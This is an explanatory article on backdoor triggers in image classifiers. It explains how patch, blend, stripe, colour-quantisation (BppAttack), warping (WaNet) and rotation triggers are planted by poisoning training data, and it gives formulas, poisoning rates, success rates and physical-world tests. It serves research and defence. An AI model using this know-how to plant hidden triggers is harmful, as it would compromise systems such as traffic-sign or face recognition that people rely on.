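# Input transformations as backdoor triggers in image classifiers

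## What is a backdoor in an image classifier, and when is its trigger a transformation?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the type of a traffic sign or the name of a person. A backdoor, which some researchers call a Trojan, is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into the classifier. The classifier works as its owner expects on ordinary pictures, but when a picture carries a particular change, called the trigger, it returns a label that the attacker chose. The first triggers were visible marks, such as a sticker on a sign. Later triggers include transformations of the whole picture, such as reducing its number of colours or bending it very slightly, which leave no single mark to point to.

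A sticker is the easiest trigger to picture. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a traffic-sign detector on data that included stop signs marked with a yellow square and labelled "speed limit". They stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. On pictures without the square, its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the altered signs, so a buyer who tested it on normal signs would have had little reason to suspect it.

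### How a classifier learns a second rule

A computer stores a picture as a grid of pixels. In a colour picture, each pixel holds three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue, which allows about 16.7 million colours, according to *Image representation*, a teaching page from Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH). The numbers for each colour form a grid called a channel, and a greyscale picture has only one channel. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers, and the classifier receives nothing else. A person may not see a change of two or three units in most of those numbers, but the change is still in the classifier's input.

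The classifier is a function f with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It computes one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training usually measures error with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the labelled class. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example in which the model assigns a picture probabilities of 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog. If the label is "chicken", the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the label is "dog", it is −log 0.10, or about 2.30. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the loss across the labelled pictures, without checking whether the labels are true.

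An attacker can exploit that by adding a trigger to a few hundred dog pictures, labeling them "chicken" and mixing them into the training set. In *SoK*, a systematic study of trigger design, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) write the resulting objective as the loss over the n ordinary examples plus the loss over the m poisoned ones. The ratio m/n is the poisoning rate. At first the model gives the poisoned pictures a high probability of "dog", so their loss is high. Answering "chicken" for every dog would increase the total loss, because the ordinary dog pictures are far more numerous. The trigger is the one feature that reliably separates the two groups, so the loss falls furthest when the model keeps its original rule and learns a second one, which is to answer "chicken" when the trigger is present. A higher poisoning rate makes the second rule easier to learn but starts to damage the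 first.

It was not obvious that an ordinary network could learn both rules. Gu and colleagues pointed out that an attacker would ideally add a separate network to detect the trigger and another to override the answer, but a customer who specifies the network's design would reject the extra parts. The attacker therefore has to encode both rules in the weights of the specified network. This worked in experiments on handwritten digits, and the first layer contained filters dedicated to the trigger.

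### The definition and its two measures

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, an attack that uses warping, write the attacker's goal as a pair of equations, and Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, an attack that uses colour quantisation, adopt the same pair in different letters:

f(x) = y  and  f(T(x)) = c(y)

Here x is a clean image, y its correct label, T the operation that adds the trigger, and c the rule that picks the attacker's label. In an all-to-one attack, c(y) is the target class for every y. In an all-to-all attack, c(y) = y + 1, except that the last class maps to the first.

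No trained network satisfies the equations for every image, so researchers measure how often they hold. Benign accuracy (BA) is the share of clean test images that the backdoored model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that receive the attacker's intended label.

Suppose an invented test set has twenty pictures of signs, five each of stop, yield, no entry and speed limit, and the target class is "speed limit". The backdoored classifier labels 18 of the 20 clean pictures correctly, so BA is 90%. The attacker then applies T to all twenty. The classifier labels the five real speed-limit signs and 14 of the other 15 signs "speed limit", which gives an ASR of 19/20, or 95%. However, the five real speed-limit signs are not evidence that the trigger works, because "speed limit" is already their correct label. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in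 *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, leave out images that already belong to the target class, which would make the ASR here 14/15, or 93%.

The difference between the two counts matters most when the ASR is low. A perfectly accurate classifier unaffected by the trigger would score 25% by the first count and zero by the second. With ten equally common classes, it would score 10% by the first count, so a defence that reduces an all-to-one ASR to 10% may have removed the backdoor completely if the ASR was measured that way.

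BA also needs to be compared with the accuracy of the same network trained without a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, Wang and colleagues report a BA of 94.54% for their all-to-one attack, against 94.88% for the clean model. On their face-attribute task the clean model reaches only 79.14%, so a BA of 79% there indicates almost no damage.

That face task also shows why all-to-one and all-to-all results should not be ranked together. Wang and colleagues' all-to-one attack on it has an ASR of 99.99% and their all-to-all attack 78.72%, although both use the same kind of operation as the trigger. In the all-to-all attack, the model must identify the true class and then shift it by one, so the ASR can hardly exceed the model's ordinary accuracy, which was 78.84%. The difference almost disappears when accuracy is near perfect. In Gu and colleagues' all-to-all attack on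 handwritten digits, only 0.56% of triggered images failed to get the shifted label.

### Fixed patterns and transformations

Most early triggers fit one formula, applied to each pixel separately:

x′ = m·t + (1 − m)·x

The pattern t is itself an image, and the mask m gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. For a patch, m is 1 inside a small region and 0 elsewhere, so the pattern replaces that region. For a blend, m is the same small value α everywhere, so the pattern lies faintly over the whole picture. With α = 0.2, a pixel of 200 under a pattern value of 50 becomes 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 200 = 170. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) blended in a Hello Kitty cartoon and, separately, random noise. They also tried a mask in the shape of a pair of glasses, which an intruder could wear.

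The general form is x′ = T(x), where T is any function that turns one image into another. Every patch and every blend is a special case, because m·t + (1 − m)·x is such a function once m and t are fixed. But some transformations cannot be written with that formula, such as shifting the picture one pixel to the right. The shift turns a row with the values 10, 10, 200, 200 into 10, 10, 10, 200 (the first value fills the gap at the edge), so the third pixel falls from 200 to 10. If its left-hand neighbour had been 90, the third pixel would have fallen to 90. For any fixed m and t, the formula always maps an old value of 200 at a given position to the same new value, so it cannot produce both results.

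The contrast is easier to see in the residual, T(x) − x. For the patch-and-blend formula, the residual is m·(t − x). This also varies a little with the picture, since a bright pixel and a dark one move different distances towards the pattern, but m and t are fixed, and anyone who recovers them has the trigger. For a genuine transformation trigger, the residual depends on what the picture shows, so the one-pixel shift changes nothing in an even grey sky and a great deal along the edge of a roof.

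A trigger can cover the whole image without being a transformation in this sense. The attack SIG, introduced in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019), adds a wave of light and dark stripes to the entire image. Every pixel in column j of an image w columns wide changes by Δ·sin(2πjf/w), where Δ sets the strength and f the number of waves (formula from *UltraClean*, a 2023 paper on a defence). Apart from clipping at 0 and 255, the residual is identical for every image. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 20 attacks, accordingly classes SIG and the blend as global but "sample-agnostic", and WaNet and BppAttack as global and "sample-specific".

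If the trigger is a fixed pattern, a defender who finds one triggered image and its original can subtract the two and add the difference to other images. Wang and colleagues want this to fail, so they use a residual R(x) that depends on the image. They require f(x + R(x)) = c(y) but f(x + R(x′)) = y for a different image x′, meaning that another image's residual must leave the answer correct. Choosing a content-dependent T does not guarantee that the trained network will meet this requirement, because the network could still learn to respond to some crude side effect of the operation that many images share.

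Position also matters less when the trigger is an operation on the whole image, because it isn't confined to one spot, although other processing may still disturb it. Li and colleagues trained a backdoor into CIFAR-10 classifiers with a 3-by-3 square in one corner. When they moved the square by two or three pixels at test time, the ASR dropped from 100% to below 50%.

The size of the change a trigger makes to an image can be hard to state. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, define a trigger as a function that changes an image by no more than a small distance and yields the target label with high probability. This distance is easy to bound for a blend, because no pixel changes by more than α on a scale from 0 to 1. For warping, they concede that it is not always possible to say under which distance the change is small. The toy shift has the same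 problem, because it lowers one pixel by 190 units even though the picture looks the same to a person.

### What the attacker controls

Attacks also differ in how much access they assume. In a data-only attack, the attacker supplies some training examples and the victim does the training. Chen and colleagues imagined an office that replaces its badges with face recognition, where one dishonest member of the data-collection team adds a few dozen pictures without knowing the network's design or the rest of the data. In their test, 57 pictures with the same purple sunglasses produced an ASR above 90% in a dataset of about 600,000 images. The 57 pictures were a tiny share of the whole dataset, but it covered 1,283 people with fewer than 500 images each on average, so they equaled roughly a tenth of a typical person's images. An attacker can also upload a poisoned dataset to GitHub or Hugging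 Face and wait for someone to train on it.

In a training-control attack, the attacker trains the model and hands it over. Gu and colleagues describe a customer who sends a network design and a training set to a cloud provider, receives the parameters, and accepts them if accuracy on a private validation set is high enough. That set contains only clean images, so the customer checks whether f(x) = y but not what the model outputs for a transformed image, f(T(x)). The provider may alter the data, the learning rate or the loss function, or set parameters by hand.

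A downloaded model carries the same risk even if the customer retrains part of it. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored American sign detector on clean Swedish signs. The resulting network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on triggered ones. A network derived from a clean detector scored 70.2% on the triggered signs, so the backdoor survived retraining but was weaker.

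WaNet and BppAttack assume that the attacker fully controls training, so their success rates do not show what an attacker could achieve with the same triggers by poisoning the dataset alone.

Poisoning attacks also differ in whether they change the labels. Dirty-label poisoning changes both the picture and its label, as with the stop signs marked "speed limit". It is effective, but the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that the attacker needs access to the labelling process, and a person who looks through the data may notice the wrong labels. Clean-label poisoning avoids these problems by adding the trigger only to training pictures that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct. At test time the attacker puts the trigger on pictures of other classes.

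A network can learn to classify a correctly labelled picture from its content, so it does not need the trigger. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) therefore first makes the target-class pictures hard to recognise, either by mixing in features of another class with a generative network or by adding a small adversarial perturbation, a change computed to mislead a classifier. Without the trigger, the loss on these pictures stayed high throughout training, which indicates that the network had come to depend on it. SIG simply adds its stripes to target-class images and leaves the labels unchanged. The attacker can use a stronger wave at test time than in the training data, which someone might inspect.

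### The usual datasets, and the path from patches

Four public datasets recur throughout this literature. Wang and colleagues list them as follows.

| Dataset | Content | Image size and channels | Classes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 28 × 28 × 1 | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Everyday objects and animals | 32 × 32 × 3 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
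| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 32 × 32 × 3 | 43 | 39,209 | 12,630 |
| CelebA | Celebrity faces | 64 × 64 × 3 | 8 | 162,770 | 19,962 |

CelebA labels its images with 40 yes-or-no attributes instead of classes, so researchers combine the three most evenly split attributes (heavy makeup, mouth slightly open, smiling) into 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes. The images in all four datasets are much smaller than phone photos, which limits what we can conclude from them about larger images.

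Backdoor triggers moved from stickers to transformations over about five years. In 2017, BadNets used patches and Chen and colleagues used blends. SIG used stripes in 2019, and triggers that imitate reflections followed in 2020. In 2021, Nguyen and Tran objected that all of these add foreign content to a picture, which people are good at spotting. They used warping instead, which only moves existing pixels. A year later, Wang and colleagues argued that people could still perceive the warping, and that rival methods, which train an extra network to generate each trigger, took too long. They used colour quantisation, a fixed rounding rule that needs no extra network.

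## How can reducing an image's colours act as a trigger?

BppAttack, by Wang and colleagues, uses colour rounding as its trigger. In its basic form, the attack rounds each of a pixel's three colour values to the nearest of 32 evenly spaced levels. The change is hard to see on a small photograph, but it removes seven-eighths of the possible values from the classifier's input, and the classifier can learn during training to associate that pattern with the attacker's label.

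The "Bpp" in BppAttack stands for bits per pixel. Reducing each colour channel from eight bits to five cuts its possible values from 256 (2^8) to 32 (2^5). A colour pixel therefore goes from 24 bits to 15, and from 16.7 million possible colours to 32,768. This is usually called colour quantisation or bit-depth reduction, and is unrelated to model quantisation, which shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely. BppAttack uses the same levels for every picture, which gives the network something constant to learn, whereas software that makes GIF files often picks a reduced palette to suit each picture.

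### The rounding rule

The operation on a single channel value x is

T(x) = round( x/(2^m − 1) · (2^d − 1) ) / (2^d − 1) · (2^m − 1)

where m is the original number of bits per channel and d the reduced number. Dividing by 2^m − 1 puts the value on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying by 2^d − 1 stretches that scale until the permitted levels are whole numbers, so that ordinary rounding finds the nearest one. The last two steps undo the first two.

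With m = 8 and the default d = 5, the two constants are 255 and 31. The 32 levels have 31 gaps between them, so the step is 255/31 = 8.23. A value of 100 becomes 100/255 · 31 = 12.16, which rounds to 12. This scales back to 12/31 · 255 = 98.7, which an ordinary image file would store as 99. No value changes by more than half a step, or 4.1. Black and white do not change, because 0 and 255 are both levels.

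Reducing an image's colours is a transformation trigger, although it treats each pixel separately. A plot of new pixel values against old ones is a straight line for the patch-and-blend formula and a staircase for rounding. With rounding, 100, 101 and 102 all become 98.7, and 103 becomes 106.9. The residual therefore jumps as the pixel value changes, and is −1.3 at 100 and +3.9 at 103. Adding the +3.9 to a pixel of 100 in another picture would give 103.9, which is not one of the 32 levels. Copying a residual from one picture to another therefore doesn't copy the trigger, which is the property Wang and colleagues wanted.

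Applying the rule a second time changes nothing, because every value is already at one of the levels. An image that someone had reduced to the same 32 levels for an innocent reason would therefore carry the basic trigger without an attacker changing it.

### How large the change is

To estimate the average change, suppose that a pixel's value is equally likely to fall anywhere within a step of width s. The rounding error e then spreads evenly between −s/2 and s/2, and the average of its square is

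(1/s) · ∫ e² de, taken from −s/2 to s/2, = s²/12

For a step of s = 8.23, the mean squared error (MSE) is s²/12 = 5.64. Its square root, about 2.4 units out of 255, is the typical size of the change. On a scale from 0 to 1, the step is 1/31, so the MSE is 1/(12 · 31²), or 8.7 × 10⁻⁵. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses this MSE in decibels as 10 · log₁₀(1/MSE), and a higher PSNR means a smaller difference from the original. Here it is about 40.6 dB.

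The assumption of an even spread works well for a varied photograph. If all 256 values are equally common, the exact average is 5.62 instead of 5.64. The assumption works badly for pictures with large flat areas, where every pixel has the same error. A plain grey card with the value 103 would have a PSNR of 36.2 dB, and one with the value 99 would have 58.9 dB. In MNIST the background is black, so rounding leaves most of the picture unchanged and alters only the grey parts of the pen strokes.

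The same calculation for other bit depths gives the following values, with step and error in units of the 0–255 scale.

| Bits per channel (d) | Levels per channel | Step | Largest error (half a step) | Expected PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 36.43 | 18.2 | 27.7 dB |
| 4 | 16 | 17.00 | 8.5 | 34.3 dB |
| 5 | 32 | 8.23 | 4.1 | 40.6 dB |
| 6 | 64 | 4.05 | 2.0 | 46.8 dB |
| 7 | 128 | 2.01 | 1.0 | 52.9 dB |

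Each bit that the attacker removes roughly doubles the step and so quadruples the MSE, which costs 6 dB or slightly more.

### Dithering

A small average error can still produce a visible flaw. If an evening sky brightens smoothly from 75 at the top to 107 near the horizon, rounding with d = 3 changes every value up to 91 to 73 and every higher value to 109. The rounded sky then jumps by 36 where the original brightened by a single unit, and a viewer sees a contour across the sky, an effect called banding. With d = 5 the jumps are only about 8 units, but they are still edges that the original photograph did not have.

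Wang and colleagues deal with banding by dithering, which spreads each pixel's rounding error over its neighbours. They use Robert Floyd and Louis Steinberg's 1976 method, which visits the pixels in reading order. At each pixel, it replaces the current value u with the nearest level Q(u) and computes the error e = u − Q(u). It then adds 7/16 of e to the pixel on the right, 3/16 to the pixel below and to the left, 5/16 to the pixel directly below, and 1/16 to the pixel below and to the right. These weights add up to 1, so the whole error goes to pixels not yet visited. If rounding made a pixel too bright, these neighbours start out slightly darker and are more likely to round down.

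Suppose every pixel in a row has the value 96, d is 3, and we pass on only the 7/16 of each pixel's rounding error that goes to the pixel on its right. The two levels nearest to 96 are 72.9 and 109.3.

| Pixel | Value after the neighbour's share | Output | Error | Share for the next pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0 | 109 | −13.3 | −5.8 |
| 2 | 90.2 | 73 | +17.3 | +7.6 |
| 3 | 103.6 | 109 | −5.7 | −2.5 |
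| 4 | 93.5 | 109 | −15.8 | −6.9 |
| 5 | 89.1 | 73 | +16.2 | +7.1 |

Plain rounding would have turned the whole row into 109, which is 13 units too bright. The dithered row is 109, 73, 109, 109, 73, which averages about 95. When all four weights are used, the average over a larger area settles close to 96, with about 64% of the pixels at 109 and the rest at 73.

In the evening sky, the proportion of pixels set to 109 rises gradually, from about 6% where the original value is 75 to about 94% where it is 107. There is no longer a line between a dark band and a bright one. The viewer's eye averages neighbouring pixels, so the sky looks close to the original gradient, with a fine grain.

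Dithering can move individual pixels further than plain rounding does. In the example, a pixel changed by 23 units, from 96 to 73, whereas plain rounding with d = 3 never moves a value by more than 18.2. A dithered pixel can move by up to a full step, with half coming from its own rounding and half from the errors it receives. For d = 5, this raises the limit from 4.1 to 8.2. If the errors of different pixels are unrelated, the MSE grows by a factor of 1 + (7² + 3² + 5² + 1²)/16², or 1.33, and the expected PSNR falls from 40.6 to about 39.4 dB, even though dithering is meant to make the picture look better.

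The pseudocode in Wang and colleagues' CVPR paper departs from this standard method. It defines the error with the opposite sign, and it replaces each neighbour's value with the current pixel's value plus a share of the error, where the standard method adds the share to the neighbour's own value. It also scans from right to left but sends part of the error to the right, to pixels it has already processed. Applying the overwriting rule from left to right along the row of 96s would give 109 for every pixel, and would still do so if the later pixels had started with different values. The example images in the paper look like the originals, so the mistake is almost certainly in the printed listing and not in the code that produced the results.

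Anyone comparing results should check which version of the trigger each experiment used, because two experiments with "BppAttack" may have used different operations. In the example that accompanies their code, Wang and colleagues set the number of levels to 32, which matches d = 5. BackdoorBench's documentation page *attack.Bpp* lists the number of levels as a setting and dithering as an option that the user can switch off. Wang and colleagues compare dithered and undithered traffic signs only in pictures and do not report how dithering affects the ASR.

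### Do people really miss the change?

Wang and colleagues reject the usual numerical distances as a test of invisibility because, they say, these agree poorly with human vision. They rely instead on vision science, citing five works to support their claim that people are insensitive to changes in colour depth. They give this insensitivity as their reason for choosing quantisation.

None of the three research papers on this list is about how many levels of a colour a person can tell apart. *Retinal receptors in rodents maximally sensitive to ultraviolet light* (1991) is about rodent vision, and Zeki's *The representation of colours in the cerebral cortex* (1980) is about the brains of macaque monkeys. Neitz and Jacobs (1986) studied people, but they looked at inherited variation. Men with normal colour vision can have one of two versions of the red-sensitive pigment, so they can differ in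 how they match colours. The list also includes Judd's *Color in business, science and industry*, which was published in 1952, before digital photographs existed.

The fifth work, a review by Marcus Nadenau and three colleagues of the vision models used in image processing, is more relevant. Nadenau's thesis from the same year, *Integration of human color vision models into high quality image compression* (2000), used such models to improve the JPEG 2000 format and reached a given perceived quality with less than half the data. Artificial texture looked real to viewers even though its pixels differed from the original ones, but viewers were very sensitive to missing texture because blurred pictures look unnatural. These findings support the idea that some large pixel differences are invisible, but they don't establish that a particular difference, such as 32 levels instead of 256, is invisible.

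Better support comes from a machine-learning paper that Wang and colleagues also cite. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) used the same rounding formula for the opposite purpose, to defend against adversarial perturbations by rounding them away. Xu and colleagues found photographs with 4 bits per channel hard to tell from the 8-bit originals, and noticed some loss below 4 bits. That fits the claim for d = 5, although it is a judgement about sample images and not an experiment with viewers. They also remark that large colour depths are often unnecessary for interpreting an image, since people recognise most black-and-white pictures without trouble. This is true of recognition, but a person who recognises a dog in a black-and-white photograph can also notice that the colour is missing.

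Direct measurements of how visible banding is are much less favourable to the attacker. In *A visual model for predicting chromatic banding artifacts*, Denes, Ash and colleagues (2019) showed nine people four squares with smooth gradients in a virtual-reality headset and asked them to pick out the one with a reduced bit depth. Over 30 trials, the procedure adjusted the bit depth to find the point at which the viewer could only just spot the difference. For gradients that changed in colour but not in brightness, the thresholds lay between 7 and 10 bits per channel. Five bits is well below that range. In a separate test with brightness gradients, darker ones needed more bits than lighter ones.

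In *Perceptually motivated model for predicting banding artefacts in high-dynamic range images*, Kim, Azimi and Mantiuk (2020) later tested gradients in three colour directions (black–white, red–green and yellow–violet) at luminances from 0.1 to 10,000 candelas per square metre. Such detailed testing suggests that people are sensitive to colour depth, at least under some conditions.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Denes and colleagues tested smooth gradients because errors are easiest to see there, and they note that busy content can hide errors that would be visible on a plain background. A CIFAR-10 photograph is 32 pixels wide and rarely contains a long, clean gradient. Denes and colleagues also used colour encodings that separate brightness from hue, so their thresholds do not translate exactly into bits of red, green and blue.

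Their model also gives a reason why dithering helps. The difference between a smooth ramp and its rounded version is a sawtooth wave, which rises steadily and drops back at each new level. The height of each tooth is the step between levels, and its width depends on how gradual the ramp is. The model splits this wave into regular stripes of different widths, weights each by the eye's sensitivity to stripes of that width, and combines the results into a probability that a viewer notices anything.

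On a screen with 60 pixels per degree of the viewer's field of view, a sky that brightens by one unit every two pixels will show bands about 16 pixels wide when d = 5. The main component of the error then repeats between three and four times per degree, which is about the spacing the eye is most sensitive to. A dither pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next repeats 30 times per degree, close to the finest detail that a person with normal eyesight can resolve. Dithering therefore shifts the error to a spacing the eye can barely see. If the viewer enlarges the picture tenfold, however, the dither pattern repeats only three times per degree and this advantage disappears.

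PSNR does not capture any of this. When Denes and colleagues fitted PSNR to their viewers' answers, the errors were about ten times as large as those of their own model. A PSNR of 40 dB is therefore a poor guide to whether a person will see bands in a sky. The claim about human vision is reasonable for small or textured pictures, especially with dithering, but it is wrong as a general statement about people.

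### What a network can pick up

A network can detect colour changes that the eye misses. If the values in clean pictures were spread evenly over the 256 possibilities, one in eight would match one of the 32 levels by chance. The chance that ten unrelated values would all match is 1 in 8^10, or about one in a billion, and a CIFAR-10 picture contains 3,072 values. A short program that counted distinct values could recognise the trigger almost without error. Dithering does not affect this test, since it only changes which of the 32 levels each pixel gets.

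A classifier has to learn some usable sign of the trigger through training, since it isn't a counting program. Its first layers compute weighted sums of nearby pixels, and some of these sums effectively subtract one pixel from the next. On a ramp with the values 100, 101, 102, 103, 104, the differences are 1, 1, 1, 1 before rounding and 0, 0, 8.2, 0 after rounding with d = 5. In smooth parts of a picture, rounding removes small differences and creates occasional larger ones, while dithering replaces many of the flat stretches with jumps of one step. Filters that compute these differences could plausibly respond to such patterns anywhere in the picture. Wang and colleagues do not examine which of these signs their networks use.

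When Xu and colleagues reduced clean CIFAR-10 pictures to 5 bits, the accuracy of an ordinary classifier fell only from 94.84% to 94.55%. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, it fell from 69.70% to 69.40%. An attacker therefore has to train the network to respond to a change that it would otherwise ignore. Wang and colleagues say that standard training has difficulty converging on such a small change, so they add contrastive adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered pictures as negative examples.

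An owner who reduced the bit depth of every incoming picture to 5 bits as a precaution would also apply the undithered trigger to clean pictures. Whether a network trained on dithered pictures would respond to these reduced pictures depends on which signs of the trigger it had learned.

### How small the change can be

The attacker wants to keep as many bits as possible because each extra bit makes the change harder to see. Wang and colleagues measured BA and ASR at different values of d in an all-to-one attack on CIFAR-10. Both were high for every d up to 6, but ASR dropped at d = 7. The researchers attribute the drop to the triggered image being too similar to the clean one for the model to tell them apart.

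That is plausible because, with d = 7, no value changes by more than one unit. Once the result is stored in whole numbers, half of the 256 possible values do not change at all. Without dithering, an image made entirely of those values would be identical to its triggered version.

Yet most pictures with d = 7 still contain enough information to identify the trigger. Half of all values lie on the 128 levels by chance, so the probability that 100 unrelated values would all do so is about 1 in 10^30, and a program that counted the values on those levels could easily detect the trigger. The limit between 6 and 7 bits therefore reflects what this network learned with this training procedure, and a different network or a longer training run might move it. The test covers one dataset of very small pictures, and the drop at d = 7 is a single point on a curve.

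For thumbnails, the attacker can use 4, 5 or 6 bits, and the default is d = 5. Below 4 bits, Xu and colleagues could see the loss in colour photographs, and above 6 bits the backdoor became unreliable. For a large picture with a clear sky, there may be no usable bit depth unless dithering hides the bands, because the viewers in the headset could detect banding in colour gradients at 7 bits or more.

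## How can bending, rotating or shifting an image act as a trigger?

Unlike colour rounding, which changes pixel values in place, geometric triggers move the content of the picture. WaNet bends a picture so slightly that the change is hard to see. A rotation or sideways shift is easy to see but could pass for the result of a tilted camera or a careless crop.

### How WaNet bends a picture

WaNet's trigger is a warping field M. For every pixel of the output, M holds two numbers, the horizontal and vertical distance to the place in the original picture that supplies the new value. The attacker generates M once, at random, and applies the same field to every triggered picture, both in training and afterwards. Nguyen and Tran wanted a field that is small and smooth and stays inside the picture. They define it as

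M = φ( ↑( ψ( rand(k, k, 2) ) × s ) )

A grid of k × k control points is spread evenly over the image, and each point gets two random numbers between −1 and 1. The function ψ divides all these numbers by their mean absolute value, so their average size is always 1. Multiplying by the strength s then makes their average size s. The arrow stands for bicubic enlargement, which fits smooth curves between the control points to give every pixel its own shift. Finally, φ clips any shift that points beyond the border, because sampling there would leave a suspicious black or plain edge.

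The default settings are k = 4 and s = 0.5, so 32 random numbers determine the whole field. If the shifts are in pixels, as the paper's description implies, the control points move an average of half a pixel in each direction.

Most of these shifts point to places between pixels, where the original image has no value, so WaNet uses bilinear resampling, a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. Suppose M points the pixel in column 12, row 8 to column 12.5, row 7.75. If the two neighbours in row 7 have the values 100 and 120, and those in row 8 have 100 and 140, the halfway values are 110 and 120. Row 8 is closer and counts for three quarters, so the new value is 0.25 × 110 + 0.75 × 120 = 117.5. The old value was 100, so the pixel changes by 17.5, about twice the largest change that colour rounding with d = 5 can make, even with dithering.

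Nguyen and Tran warped and relabelled 10% of the training pictures and used another 20% as negative examples. Their all-to-one ASR ranged from 98.78% on GTSRB to 99.86% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it was 99.55%, with a BA of 94.15%. The random choice of warping field made little difference. Eight CIFAR-10 models, each with a different field, had an average ASR of 99.40% ± 0.21 points.

A larger s moves the content further, and a larger k puts more bends into the same space. Nguyen and Tran judged the warp almost invisible for k below 6 and s below 0.75. When they set either value very low on CIFAR-10, the ASR fell, because a barely changed picture with a wrong label resembles an ordinary labelling mistake. As the settings increased, the ASR rose and then levelled off near 100%, while BA stayed stable throughout.

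### Larger pictures need a different warp

Those settings suit pictures 32 pixels wide. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a shift of half a pixel is a seventh as large relative to the content, and four control points per side are so far apart that neighbouring pixels move almost together. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) tested the warp on 30 ImageNet classes at that size, poisoning only the data and using no negative examples. With s doubled to 1, the ASR was 6.87% for k = 4, 14.98% for k = 32, 91.69% for k = 128 and 96.22% for k = 224.

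At k = 224 there is one control point per pixel, so the enlargement step smooths nothing and every pixel moves independently. The trigger that worked was therefore random jitter rather than the gentle bend that Nguyen and Tran had judged almost invisible.

The original settings can work on large pictures, but they sometimes make the network much less accurate on clean ones. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) used k = 4 and s = 0.5 on 15 dog breeds at 224 × 224 pixels, with BackdoorBench's version of the attack. The ASR was 99.57%, but the network classified only 66.53% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 86.93% for a network with a patch backdoor. A buyer would probably notice this gap. On a set of food pictures, the ASR was 34.91%.

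Results are better for the attacker on CLIP, a newer type of large model that matches pictures with text. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reports results for WaNet on CLIP after prompt tuning, which adapts the model to a task by training a small set of input vectors. The ASR on ImageNet was 96.32% for classes seen in tuning and 90.02% for unseen ones. On satellite pictures, it was 86.79% for seen classes and 44.36% for unseen ones.

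### Photographing a bent picture

A camera adds its own distortions, so Nguyen and Tran tested whether the warp would still trigger the backdoor in a photograph of the image. They showed 50 clean and 50 triggered pictures on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The network classified 98% of the clean photographs correctly, and the attack succeeded on 96% of the triggered ones.

That is 49 and 48 pictures out of 50. If the pictures were a random sample, 48 successes would give a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 99.5% for the true ASR. The test is good evidence that photographing a screen does not destroy the trigger, at least with that screen and that phone. It is too small to show whether photographing the screen lowers the ASR by one percentage point or ten, and Nguyen and Tran do not break the result down by distance, angle or lighting.

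*Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* reports much less favourable results from a later test, in which triggered pictures were printed and photographed with an iPhone 12 from 30 to 40 centimetres away. WaNet's ASR was 76.19% on the dogs and 20.00% on the food, while accuracy on clean photographs was 33.33% and 50.00%. With twice as much poisoned data, the ASR on food rose to 96.67%, but accuracy on clean photographs fell to 3.33%. A network that classified every photograph as "bread", the target class, could have produced similar figures.

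These samples were also small (the percentages are consistent with 42 dog pictures and 30 food pictures), and the networks were already poor at classifying clean files. The test is a reason not to assume that Nguyen and Tran's result on thumbnails holds for printed pictures of a normal size, though it doesn't refute the result itself.

Reducing an image's resolution damages the trigger more than photographing the image on a screen does. *Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) shrank CIFAR-10 pictures and enlarged them again with a network that fills in plausible detail, which cut WaNet's ASR from 100% to 5.2%. Shrinking the pictures and padding their edges left the ASR at 59.2%. The trigger probably held up better in the phone test because the screen showing the thumbnail has many more pixels than the thumbnail itself, so bends of half a pixel can survive in the photograph, while shrinking the thumbnail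 averages them away.

In both camera tests, a computer had bent the pictures before anyone displayed or printed them. An attacker cannot apply a half-pixel bend to a real object such as a car, so WaNet works through a camera only when the camera is pointed at a picture that has already been bent. Rotation also works on real objects.

### Rotating a stop sign

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Just Rotate it*, poisoned the training data of traffic-sign and face classifiers with rotated pictures that carried the target label. The attack changes only the training data. Image software normally fills the corners of a rotated picture with black triangles, and a network could learn to respond to them instead of the rotation. The researchers avoided this by rotating a larger original and then cropping it, so that real background filled the corners.

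In the single-class version, only stop signs carry the trigger, and the target class is "speed limit 20". In the multiple-class version, any sign can carry it. The team then tested the same trained networks on photographs of a real stop sign outdoors. They turned the sign to each angle, using a phone taped to it as a level, and took 30 photographs per angle. The table gives the ASR on digital pictures and on the photographs.

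| Signs that carry the trigger | Poisoning rate | Test | 15° | 30° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 0.01% | Digital | 14.69% | 61.97% | 69.25% | 64.81% |
| Stop signs | 0.01% | Real sign | 0.00% | 60.00% | 69.99% | 55.55% |
| Stop signs | 0.05% | Digital | 65.92% | 87.16% | 90.00% | 92.46% |
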